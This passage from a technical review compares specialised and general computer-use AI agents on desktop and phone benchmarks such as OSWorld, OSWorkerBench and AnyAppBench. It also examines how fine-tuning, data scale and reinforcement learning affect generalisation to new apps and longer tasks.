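| o3 | general | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% | 8.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro (July version) | general | 31.9% | – | 40.0% | 8.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | general | 9.7% | – | 10.3% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general | 4.4% | – | 5.0% | 0.6 |
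| OpenCUA-72B | specialised | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 6.0 |
| OpenCUA-32B | specialised | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 5.1 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | specialised | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% | 4.5 |
| UI-TARS-72B | specialised | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 3.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | specialised | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 2.9 |

No specialised model gained more than six points with extra steps, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's gain is barely larger than the spread between its repeated runs. The closed general models in the table gained between 8 and 20 points. But Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which are also general, gained almost nothing, so broad training alone does not enable a model to use extra steps. A model that can do only one task in twenty will mostly fail even with the additional steps.

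OpenAI's two models are the most informative pair to compare because they share a developer and XLANG Lab published their results on the same day. The specialised model beat o3 at every step limit, but its lead shrank from 17 points at 15 steps to 7.5 at 100. This fits the idea that GUI training made the specialised model efficient at operating programs, while o3, which was trained to reason at length, was better at recovering from mistakes.

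The evidence for long tasks is still indirect. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, so few tasks require 100 steps, and models probably use the extra steps for detours and second attempts. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from a limit above 50 steps. The models with large gains are also commercial, while nearly all the specialised models are open and some are small, so the difference could come from general capability. The pattern may also be out of date, because the official results include UI-TARS-2 and Holo3 at only one step limit.

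### Finishing a task and getting partway on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, which the same lab released in June 2026, tests long tasks directly. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, find an employee number in an old report, and react to a new email that arrives halfway through.

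*OSWORLD 2.0* tested only general models at launch. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks. In an analysis by task length, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model completed any task that takes over 163 minutes.

Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, now publishes an *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, which combines the launch results, selected scores from December and Qwen-CUA's results.

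| Reported | Model | Kind | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | general | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| June 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | general | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA-Max | specialised | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA | specialised | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.7 | general | 2.5% | 22.5% |
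| December 2026 | Claude Opus 5, higher entry | general | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| December 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | general | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| December 2026 | Claude Opus 5, lower entry | general | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | general | 26.9% | 62.0% |

The two Opus 5 entries differ by 13 points even though both are for maximum reasoning effort, and the leaderboard does not explain why. Steel, a site that tracks AI leaderboards, points out that the benchmark's August release changed some tasks and their grading, which may explain the gap.

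Companies usually advertise partial-credit scores, which are much higher than full-completion scores. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel lists as partial credit on the subset of tasks that can run offline. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the same kind of figure. On a modified set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on partial credit but 41.7% on full completion. Comparing any of these partial-credit scores with the 20.6% from June would greatly exaggerate the progress. The best full-completion score has roughly doubled in six months, but models still fail to finish most long tasks.

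All 24 entries on Snorkel's main list are general models, so the evidence on specialised models comes from Qwen-CUA's developers. Qwen-CUA outscored Qwen3.7, the same company's general model, on both long tasks (18.5% against 2.5%) and OSWorld-Verified (86.2% against 73.3%), and its relative advantage was much larger on the long tasks. If computer-use training usually produced skills that fail on long tasks, the advantage should have been smaller there. However, Qwen-CUA's training included long workflows, and the paper does not identify Qwen3.7 as the model it started from, so the scores are not a before-and-after measurement.

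By contrast, even the lower of Claude Opus 5's entries on OSWorld 2.0 is ten points above Qwen-CUA-Max, although Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below Qwen-CUA on OSWorld-Verified, at 83.4%. Part of the OSWorld 2.0 gap could arise because Claude could send several actions in one turn, whereas Qwen-CUA sends one at a time and took 219 turns per task on average. But batching raised Claude Opus 4.8's full completion by only two points, from 18.5% to 20.6%, so it is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

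Batching also makes it harder to interpret how scores change with the step limit. When the limit rose from 150 to 500, Claude Opus 4.7, acting once per turn, improved from 4.6% to 13.9%. GPT-5.5, which always batches, stayed at 13.0% throughout. It spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces instead of clicking. A score that doesn't rise with the limit can therefore mean that the model had already done what it could in few turns.

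### Office work and professional software

OSWorkerBench, which Tencent's developers built alongside their specialised model UI-Mate, is the fullest side-by-side test of specialised and general models on long desktop tasks. It has 100 office tasks in 41 applications, such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. Tasks need more than three applications on average and have a limit of 200 steps. *UI-Mate* also reports OSWorld-Verified scores for most of the same models, so readers can see which ones still perform well when tasks get longer.

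| Model | Kind | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorkerBench, full completion | OSWorkerBench, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general | – | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 83.4% | 62.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | general | 81.2% | 55.0% | 81.5% |
| UI-Mate-27B | specialised | 77.0% | 41.0% | 76.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | general | 73.1% | 40.7% | 72.4% |
| UI-Mate-9B | specialised | 66.2% | 34.0% | 66.6% |
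| Qwen3.6-27B | general | 52.5% | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| ScaleCUA-9B | specialised | 68.7% | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| EvoCUA-32B | specialised | 56.7% | 16.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | general | – | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | specialised | 25.4% | 4.3% | 9.2% |

ScaleCUA-9B beats the general Qwen3.6-27B by 16 points on OSWorld-Verified but trails it by 7 on OSWorkerBench, where EvoCUA-32B also drops behind Qwen3.6-27B. On Windows tasks, ScaleCUA scored 38.1%, barely above the 37.5% of Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was built on. *ComputerSD* (2026) reports 41.8% for Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld-Verified, which runs on Linux. ScaleCUA's training therefore seems to have added about 27 points on Linux and almost none on Windows, which indicates poor transfer. ScaleCUA still finished three times as many OSWorkerBench tasks as Qwen3.5-9B, so specialisation did help with long tasks, but much less than its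 OSWorld-Verified score would suggest.

UI-Mate did not show the same weakness. UI-Mate-27B beat its base model, Qwen3.6-27B, by 24.5 points on OSWorld-Verified, 19.1 on Windows and 17.7 on OSWorkerBench. But Tencent's developers designed OSWorkerBench, ran the competing models on it and adapted those models' settings to it. They also let UI-Mate-27B keep all its earlier reasoning in context, while the other models kept their usual OSWorld settings. Some of ScaleCUA's drop may be due to unsuitable settings.

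UI-Mate falls further behind the strongest general models as tasks get longer. It trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 6 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 21 on OSWorkerBench, though the OSWorkerBench gap is under 5 points when partial credit is counted. UI-Mate typically completes most of a task but leaves a field blank or omits the final notification. These errors come more from losing track of the task than from being unable to operate the software.

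The developers also tested UI-Mate-27B on 33 of the tasks with an outline of the procedure for each, made from a stronger agent's successful run on the same task. Its full-completion rate rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. Evidently, much of what the model lacked was knowledge of which steps to take and in what order.

*Workflow-GYM* (2026), from ByteDance, ran a similar test on six general models but no specialised ones, so it cannot rank the two kinds. Its 338 tasks use professional software for work such as 3D modelling and mapping, and each takes an expert 30 to 110 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finishing 30.7% of the tasks. It did worse on longer tasks, finishing 39% of those with up to 44 steps and 21% of those with more than 60.

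Step-by-step instructions written by an expert raised GPT-5.4's score from 17.9% to 28.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 30.7% to 33.4%. Kimi K2.6 scored highest with instructions, at 36.1%. Even with most of the planning done for them, the general models each failed at least 63.9% of the tasks. They still misplaced clicks, stopped early and skipped steps. Further training on specific programs might correct some of these errors, which is an argument for specialised models in unusual software.

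In *OS-Wizard* (2026), a fine-tuned 27B model finished 64.1% of the tasks in ScienceBoard, a test on scientific desktop software, while the newer general model Qwen3.8-27B finished 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 42.6%. It is doubtful that a small specialised model outperforms the best closed models on this software, because the *Qwen-CUA* paper reports 65.1% on ScienceBoard for GPT-5.5, an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to be 22 points worse than its older one, so the two teams probably ran the benchmark differently. The advantage over Qwen3.8-27B is more believable, since both scores come from one paper.

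### Why the two labels are blurring

OSWorld labels models as general or specialised based partly on what their developers emphasise, and researchers apply these labels inconsistently. The official results list EvoCUA as general, while *ComputerSD* and *UI-Mate* call it specialised. The results also list one July 2025 version of UI-TARS as general and UI-TARS-2 as specialised, although the leaderboard links both to the same paper. In its July 2025 summary, XLANG Lab put specialised models at 25–40% and cited UI-TARS, at 40.0%, as the example. The only 40.0% in the official results from that date is for Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, which is listed as general. Excluding that score from the specialised group, the group's best score was 34.8%, and its scores hardly overlapped with those of the general models.

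The deeper reason is that developers now train general models for computer use too. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, notes that major releases increasingly prioritise it. In July 2025, the higher-scoring of OpenAI's two models was computer-use-preview, a separate specialised model. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new" in the general model GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026).

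Specialised models now start from much stronger general models than before. Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in July 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, with an eighth of the parameters, reaches 41.8% before any specialised training, well above UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Some of a recent specialised model's success therefore comes from its base model. Other specialised models are taking on a wider range of tasks. H Company now presents Holo4, the successor to Holo3, as one model that clicks through screens, writes code and calls programming interfaces. *ComputerSD* still labels Qwen3-VL-8B "general" in its results table after further training on computer use, although the model would count as specialised under Song and colleagues' definition.

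Relabelling a few entries changes what the order at the top of OSWorld-Verified means, though not the order itself. Claude Fable 5 and Qwen-CUA differ in size, base model, the amount and type of computer-use training, and the program that runs them, so the difference in their scores cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. The leaderboard also doesn't measure how well either model works outside Linux. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of 300 long tasks on several platforms, found that all three frontier models it tested beat people on Linux, but the best results were 25.6 points below human performance on macOS and 33.5 below on iOS. Uneven transfer between platforms therefore affects frontier models as well as small fine-tuned ones.

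## Experiments that measure a model before and after fine-tuning

Released models differ in base model, size and software, which makes it hard to tell how much fine-tuning affects their scores. Testing one model before and after fine-tuning, on the same tasks and with the same prompt, removes these differences, so any change in the score comes from the training or from chance.

The meaning of a change in accuracy after fine-tuning depends on which tasks are tested. Suppose training on 50 apps raises a model's accuracy in those apps by 30 points. In other apps, the model might gain 20 points, gain nothing or lose 10. A gain of 20 would mean that most of the learning carries over, while no gain would mean that the model had learned only those 50 apps. The gap between familiar and new apps widens in all three cases, so a wide gap alone doesn't show that training did harm. Song and colleagues'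 claim that fine-tuning reduces a model's ability to generalise requires evidence of lower accuracy in other apps after training.

Telling these outcomes apart requires a score from before fine-tuning and test apps that were absent from training. The earlier score can understate the model's ability, because the model may choose the right button but describe it in a format that the test doesn't accept. A handful of training examples will correct that, and part of the measured gain then comes from learning the answer format rather than learning to use apps.

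### How accuracy grows with more recordings

Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, measured how much a model gains from training on more recorded tasks, both in apps it trained on and in new ones. Over a year, 20 annotators at Google recorded 15,283 tasks in 833 Android apps. Each task has a high-level instruction that states the goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and low-level instructions for single steps, such as "set the hours to 6". A low-level instruction mainly requires the model to find the right control, while a high-level one also requires it to work out what to do next.

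The training set had 13,604 recordings from 769 apps. One test set drew on the same pool of apps. A second contained 64 apps absent from training, a third contained new tasks, and a fourth contained apps from new categories. Some recordings appeared in more than one of the last three sets. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a text-only language model that received a list of the elements on the screen instead of a screenshot. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. The score is the share of individual steps in which the model's action matched the recording.

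| Recordings used in training | High-level, familiar apps | High-level, new apps | Low-level, familiar apps | Low-level, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

With high-level instructions, accuracy rose by 44 points in familiar apps and 33 points in new ones from the smallest training set to the largest, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. The gap between familiar and new apps grew from about 1 point to 12, but accuracy in new apps more than doubled. These results don't support the idea that fine-tuning makes a model worse in unfamiliar apps.

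Some of the gain shared by familiar and new apps probably came from learning the answer format. On a sample of 500 steps with high-level instructions, fine-tuning on five recordings raised the model's accuracy in familiar apps from 19.5% to 30.3%, and the model can't have learned much about 769 apps from five recordings. After the first 100 recordings, it gained a further 27.5 points in familiar apps and 16.1 in new ones, so a little under 60% of that later improvement carried over to new apps.

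Enlarging the add-on improved accuracy only in familiar apps. With all 13,604 recordings, raising the rank from 4 to 64 increased high-level accuracy in familiar apps from 65.5% to 70.8%, while accuracy in new apps went from 58.7% to 58.5%. Low-level accuracy rose by 2.5 points in familiar apps and did not rise in new ones. The larger add-on seems to have stored details of the training apps that were useless elsewhere. This is overfitting in the statistical sense, but it is mild because accuracy in new apps barely fell.

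The real gap may be slightly larger than the table shows. Screens in the new-app test had 185 elements on average, compared with about 222 in the familiar apps, so they were probably a little easier. That would explain why the model trained on 100 recordings did better on low-level steps in new apps than in familiar ones.

This gap has large consequences over a long task. If steps succeeded independently, a model with 70.8% accuracy per step would complete about 1.1% of 13-step tasks, and one with 58.5% would complete about 0.1%. When Li and colleagues measured whole tasks, the fine-tuned model got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks but only 7.6% of six-step tasks. Fine-tuning still helped on longer tasks, since a larger version of PaLM 2 without fine-tuning never completed a task of more than five steps.

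### How far the trend can be trusted

Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of recordings. For high-level instructions, each tenfold increase in data added about 13 points in familiar apps and 9 or 10 outside them. The researchers extended these lines to estimate how many recordings a reliable agent would need. They assumed that a five-step task requires 99% accuracy per step to succeed 95% of the time, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95.

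| Goal | Recordings needed, familiar domain | Recordings needed, outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps correct | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps correct | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step tasks completed | 2 million | 150 million |

(The paper's conclusion gives 1 million instead of 500,000 for the first goal in familiar apps.) Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning could make low-level skills reliable everywhere at a high but feasible cost, but that more recordings alone might never produce reliable planning in new apps.

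These estimates are very rough. The largest is about 11,000 times the size of the dataset behind it, and a straight-line trend must fail somewhere before 100% accuracy. They imply that going from 60 million to 150 million recordings would cut errors outside the training domain from 5% to 1%. That looks much too optimistic, because in the actual data, increasing the number of recordings nearly fourteenfold, from 1,000 to 13,604, only cut high-level errors in new apps from 49% to 42%.

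By contrast, the scoring method lowers scores, because it marks many valid alternatives to the recorded action as wrong. For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators list every valid action at each step of 508 phone tasks, and found an average of 2.95 per step. A perfect agent might therefore never reach 99% agreement with one person's recordings, however much data it trained on.

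The estimates were also based on people recording the data, but developers have since automated much of this work. For *GUI-360°*, Microsoft and its partners used 15 virtual machines to run GPT-4o on tasks in Windows software, then ran GPT-4.1 on the tasks it failed. The two models completed only 26% of the tasks, but this yielded over 17,000 successful recordings, more than Google's annotators made in a year. An AI judge decided which runs had succeeded and agreed with people on 86 of 100 sampled runs, so the cheaper data also contains more mistakes.

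### Training on the apps in the test

*GUI-360°* reports some of the largest gains from fine-tuning. In its grounding test, the model receives a screenshot and a description of the next step, and has to click inside the correct control.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT on GUI-360° |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 35.8% | 82.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (specialised) | 62.3% | 82.5% |
| o3 (general) | 30.0% | – |
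| GPT-5 (general) | 25.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 (general) | 11.4% | – |

After fine-tuning, a 7B model located controls about three times as accurately as GPT-5. UI-TARS started 26 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL because of its earlier GUI training, but this lead disappeared after both were fine-tuned on the same data. For an agent that will be used in one program, recordings of that program apparently matter more than a specialised starting model.

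However, the training and test data both cover only Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so the test included no app that was new to the fine-tuned models. The two sets probably share many documents too, since the builders prepared only 66 template files, which served about 95% of the collected user requests. A model could therefore have been trained and tested on the same spreadsheet.

Fine-tuning also raised Qwen2.5-VL's share of fully correct steps from 17.5% to 50.1% when it worked from screenshots. When the models also received a list of the controls on the screen, GPT-4.1's share rose from 2.8% to 39.2%, well above the fine-tuned model's 25.8%. GPT-4.1 was evidently much better at choosing actions than its screenshot score indicated, and much of the small model's advantage with screenshots alone came from finding the right spot on the screen.

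ColorBench's training experiment covers longer tasks. Song and colleagues trained two versions of GUI-Owl, already a specialised model, further on recordings of Chinese apps to fill gaps in its knowledge.

| Model | SR, one app | SR, several apps | SR, all tasks | CR, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B, before | 25.7% | 16.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B, after | 31.1% | 19.8% | 24.6% | 43.8% |
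| GUI-Owl-32B, before | 36.5% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| GUI-Owl-32B, after | 40.5% | 26.7% | 32.6% | 47.1% |

Each model finished seven more of the 175 tasks after fine-tuning, but the published totals don't show how many tasks each one gained and lost. If the 7B model gained seven and lost none, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If it gained 17 and lost 10, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in four. Still, both models improved on both kinds of task and made more partial progress.

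The gains on tasks that involve several apps are evidence against the view that further app training damages performance on long tasks. They aren't evidence of generalisation, though, because the training was meant to teach the models about the kind of apps in the benchmark. Testing the same two models on unrelated apps, before and after the training, would show whether the seven extra tasks came with worse performance elsewhere.

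### Opening the app and declaring the task finished

Fine-tuning may improve a model at most actions but leave it so weak at one or two that whole tasks fail. Im and colleagues found this pattern in three small models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also tested the base model, so their results compare performance before and after fine-tuning, although three different developers did the training. The test accepts any valid action at each step but then continues along one fixed route, so it can't measure how well a model recovers from a mistake.

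| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, ignoring the opening and finishing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| UI-Genie-7B | 1.6% | 39.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.7% | 32.1% |

On the full test, two of the three fine-tuned models did worse than their base model. When the researchers left out the steps in which a model opens the app or declares the task finished, all three did better than the base model, by 3 to 10 points. The full scores alone don't show that the two models' failures were concentrated in these two kinds of action.

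Im and colleagues suggest that unbalanced training data is the likely cause. A recording contains many clicks but only one action that opens an app and one that finishes the task. At their benchmark's average length of about eight steps, 1,000 recordings would contain 1,000 examples of opening an app, 1,000 of finishing and roughly 6,200 of all other actions. They recommend showing the model the two rare actions more often during training, but they did not test this.

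The Google dataset allows a check on this explanation, because the researchers added a finishing step to every recording. Finishing steps were therefore not scarce, making up 13,604 of the 70,796 training steps (19%). Yet the fine-tuned model got finishing right less often than any other action, in 38.6% of cases with high-level instructions. In another 31% of cases, it tried to scroll instead. It got long presses right in 71.4% of cases, although they are rare in the data, and opening an app in 93.3%, although a task seldom requires this more than once.

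Frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues point out that users rarely mention the end of a task, so the model has to know how the task should go to recognise when it is finished. That makes finishing partly a planning problem. But even when the instruction for that step was "terminate", the model chose the right action only 67.5% of the time, and neither frequency nor planning explains that well.

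*GUI-360°* gives slight evidence of the same weakness. After SFT, Qwen2.5-VL chose better actions when working from screenshots, but its accuracy in judging whether to continue or finish fell from 96.4% to 93.9% in Word and from 97.4% to 96.2% in PowerPoint.

GUI-Owl's score of zero on 508 tasks may have a simpler cause. The same 7B model finished 36 tasks in ColorBench, where every task starts on the home screen, so it can open apps. In MobiBench, it may have opened apps or signalled the end of a task in a form that the benchmark didn't recognise. If so, converting the model's outputs better would help, but balancing the training data would not.

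### Forgetting after GUI training

The robot and navigation models described earlier lost much of their general ability after training on actions. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a comparable test of a GUI model. It compares the 27B version of Qwen-UI-Agent with its starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 13 benchmarks outside ordinary app operation. The developers ran both models themselves.

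| Benchmark | Ability tested | Before GUI training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | university-level questions with images | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| MathVision | mathematics with diagrams | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge and reasoning | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| BFCL-v4 | calling software tools | 71.3% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | work in a text terminal | 41.1% | 50.1% |
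| QwenClawBench | multi-step agent tasks | 48.5% | 44.2% |

The model averaged 83.4% on the seven tests of general ability both before and after fine-tuning. It also improved on five of the six tests of agent work, unsurprisingly, since its training included terminal commands and web searches. The only noticeable loss was about four points on QwenClawBench. Extensive GUI training therefore need not cause severe forgetting.

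Four other specialised models did much worse. OpenCUA-72B scored 31.0% on MMMU-Pro and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 39.5%, and none of the four exceeded 9% on Terminal-Bench. Alibaba's table leaves out the models that these four started from, some of which are older and weaker than Qwen3.5, so it can't show how much ability the four lost through ordinary GUI training and how much they never had.

The same report also gives before-and-after scores for locating controls on UI-Vision, which covers desktop software. The 27B model rose from 46.6% to 70.0%, the 4B model from 32.6% to 51.6%, and the version that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time from 52.3% to 65.9%. The 4B model gained 19 points and the 27B model gained 23, a smaller difference than we would expect if small models were especially prone to overfitting, as the 7B results in ColorBench might suggest. These scores only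 measure locating controls, and the results for planning could be different.

On WebArena, a benchmark of complete tasks on websites, the report lists 41.5% for the base model and 73.6% for Qwen-UI-Agent. Alibaba corrected some faulty answers and scoring scripts before testing Qwen-UI-Agent, and the table doesn't mark the base model's score as one Alibaba measured under the same conditions. The corrections may account for some of the 32-point rise, though probably not most of it.

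### How developers try to prevent overfitting

To keep Qwen-UI-Agent from becoming too narrow, its developers had strong models generate and attempt tasks before training, and kept the successful parts of the attempts. These included useful parts of failed runs, such as the steps an agent took to get from a wrong screen back to the right path, which perfect recordings lack. The developers found that selecting data step by step worked at least as well as keeping only complete runs that a program had checked, but they give no figures.

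They then trained separate expert models for phones, desktop computers, websites and online research. Each expert trained mainly on its own field, with a controlled amount of data from the others. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, this mixture preserves shared skills and reduces overfitting to one field. Finally, they merged the experts' parameters into a single model, so that one system could work in all four fields without much further training.

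Both steps are plausible, but the results tables don't include an expert trained without the mixture or the experts before merging. Merging could have fully preserved the experts' skills or lowered each expert's score by a few points. The finished model performs well, but the paper asserts the benefit of these two steps without measuring it.

To protect the model's general abilities, the developers also trained it on examples unrelated to GUIs. They collected questions on mathematics, coding, images and other subjects, had the starting model answer them, and kept only the correct answers. They added a small proportion of these to the SFT data. According to the report, training on questions the starting model could already answer preserved its abilities much better than training on harder questions it got wrong.

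The model has nothing new to learn from its own correct answers, but the loss formula for SFT shows why including them in GUI training can help preserve its earlier behaviour. If the model gives each word fragment of a correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss per fragment is about 0.1, and training on that answer hardly changes the model. If GUI training later lowers the probability to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.7, and training on the old example pushes the probability back up. Harder questions produce a high loss from the start, so training on them moves the model towards new behaviour, in a different direction from the GUI recordings.

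The small changes on the general benchmarks are consistent with this account but do not test it, because the comparison has no version of Qwen-UI-Agent trained without the retained examples. The merging, the mixed data or a gentle training schedule could also have limited the forgetting. The report also suggests that broad abilities may help the agent with unusual app tasks, but testing this would require two versions with equal GUI training and different general ability.

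The phone maker vivo divides training differently, according to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*. Its model first gets continued pre-training on very large numbers of single steps, along with examples of calling software tools. A correct click is useful at this stage even if the agent later failed the task. SFT then teaches planning with a smaller set of carefully checked complete runs. This division fits the Google results, in which skill at single steps transferred to new apps more easily than the ability to work out the steps from a goal.

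BlueLM-GUI's developers also try to vary the tasks instead of just adding recordings. They map each app's functions, create requests for them and word the requests in several ways, from exact directions to a remark such as "I'm about to board a plane and won't have internet". When an agent completes only the first part of a request, the system can shorten the request to match. For instance, a run that downloaded a language pack but never switched on voice translation becomes a correct example of downloading a language pack. The varied wording should make the model less dependent on particular phrases, but it doesn't prepare the model for a new layout, because the apps stay the same.

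### What reinforcement learning adds

SFT shows a model what to do but doesn't directly penalise its habitual mistakes. Qwen-UI-Agent therefore goes through two stages of RL after SFT, the first of which corrects single actions. The developers identified six recurring mistakes: choosing the wrong one of several similar controls, misreading an order or ranking, handling only some of the required items, declaring success too early, repeating useless actions, and failing to use rare but necessary actions. They searched old runs for these mistakes and created new tasks where they had too few examples.

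This approach resembles the remedy that Im and colleagues proposed for openings and finishes, since it deliberately makes rare situations common in training. The reward for an action is

r = F × (w₁C + w₂CQ − λ₁S − λ₂L).

F is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise. C measures whether the model chose the right type of action, and Q measures how good the action's details are, such as the position of a click. S penalises wrong actions of a sensitive kind, L penalises repetition, and the other symbols are weights. If w₁ and w₂ were both 0.5, a click in the right place would earn 1, a click in a completely wrong place would earn 0.5, and typing when a click was needed would earn nothing. A click that repeats earlier ones would lose part of its reward.

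RL can also narrow a model's behaviour. During RL, the developers saw the model's choices become less varied and its written reasoning shorter. To stop it from settling into a few fixed responses, they added a term that rewards variety and set limits on the length of the reasoning. A model with less varied choices may do well on familiar screens but have no alternative to try when its usual action fails.

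The second stage rewarded the model only for completing whole tasks, because a click can look right and still make the task hard to finish. Coding agents created about 10,000 tasks, each with a program to check the result. They also filled the simulated phones with consistent emails, photos and calendar entries, so that training wasn't limited to the data supplied with a benchmark. Tasks that the model sometimes completed got the most attempts. Tasks that it always failed stayed in a reserve with a few attempts each, and moved into full training once the model began to complete them.

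In principle, a model trained with this kind of RL should handle unfamiliar screens better than one trained with SFT alone, because it practises on the screens its own mistakes lead to. To test this, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same apps, one with SFT alone and one with both SFT and RL, and compare them in apps that neither had seen.

The experiments above don't compare SFT with RL. The abstract of *GUI-360°* mentions significant gains from RL, but its results tables cover only SFT. ColorBench labels its two further-trained models "RL" and includes no SFT versions of them. Alibaba's benchmark tables compare the base model with the final model, which has been through every stage of training.

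Alibaba trained Qwen-UI-Agent with RL on simulated phones built from the MobileWorld benchmark's environment and on desktops built from OSWorld's virtual machine. The model's 82.1% on MobileWorld therefore measures performance on new tasks in familiar apps. For MobileWorld-Real, the developers kept the test tasks and runs out of training, but they also trained the model on real phones with more than 150 apps, which may include the apps used in the test.

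## Experiments that keep the task and change the app

Most phone benchmarks pair each task with one app, so a high score can mean that an agent has learned the task or only that it has learned the app. Training on a benchmark's own apps, as Alibaba did for Qwen-UI-Agent, makes these even harder to distinguish. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) separated them by giving agents the same task in several apps that do the same job.

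### The design of AnyAppBench

Tran and colleagues' benchmark, AnyAppBench, extends the older AndroidWorld. They took 11 apps from AndroidWorld, added 41 others and sorted all 52 into ten categories, such as calendars, contacts and clocks. Each category has ten task templates, and each template runs in every app in its category, which makes 520 pairs of task and app. Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the aim of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new.

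One clock task, for example, is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM. The instruction and the condition for success stay the same in all six clock apps, but the buttons, the menus and the way the app stores an alarm differ. For each app, a separate program checks the app's stored data or final screen for an active alarm at that time, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

Tran and colleagues kept a pair only if a person could finish the task with the six actions the agents have: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key and wait. They chose all the apps before testing any agent, and left out apps that looked too much like others in the same category. The new apps are therefore more varied than a random selection, so the average user might see a smaller drop than the benchmark shows.

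### The average drop

The test covered 13 agents, including five specialised models and five general ones. The 11 agents without a separate grounding model to place their clicks finished 38.7% of tasks in the original AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points (95% interval 9.1 to 14.1). All 13 agents, including the two with a grounding model, scored lower in the new apps, both on AndroidWorld's tasks and on the new tasks.

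Results varied widely between apps. On the new clock tasks, the 13 agents averaged 86.8% in Google Clock but 17.6% in Clock You. On the new map tasks, they did slightly better in the two new apps (43.2% and 41.0%) than in AndroidWorld's own map app (35.2%). GPT-5.1 created a contact and starred it in Google Contacts. In Right Contact, it typed the same name and number but never finished saving the entry and marking it as a favourite.

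Some of the average drop may therefore occur because AndroidWorld's apps are easier to use. Even an agent that had never seen any of the 52 apps might do better in Google Clock than in Clock You. To isolate the effect of training, we have to test differently trained models in the same apps.

### Points lost and shares lost

Tran and colleagues divided each agent's results into four groups according to whether the task and the app come from AndroidWorld. In the table, "familiar" means that AndroidWorld includes the task or app, whether or not the model trained on it.

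| Model | Kind | Familiar task, familiar app | Familiar task, new app | New task, familiar app | New task, new app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Voyager-4B | specialised | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | specialised | 42.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 28.7% |
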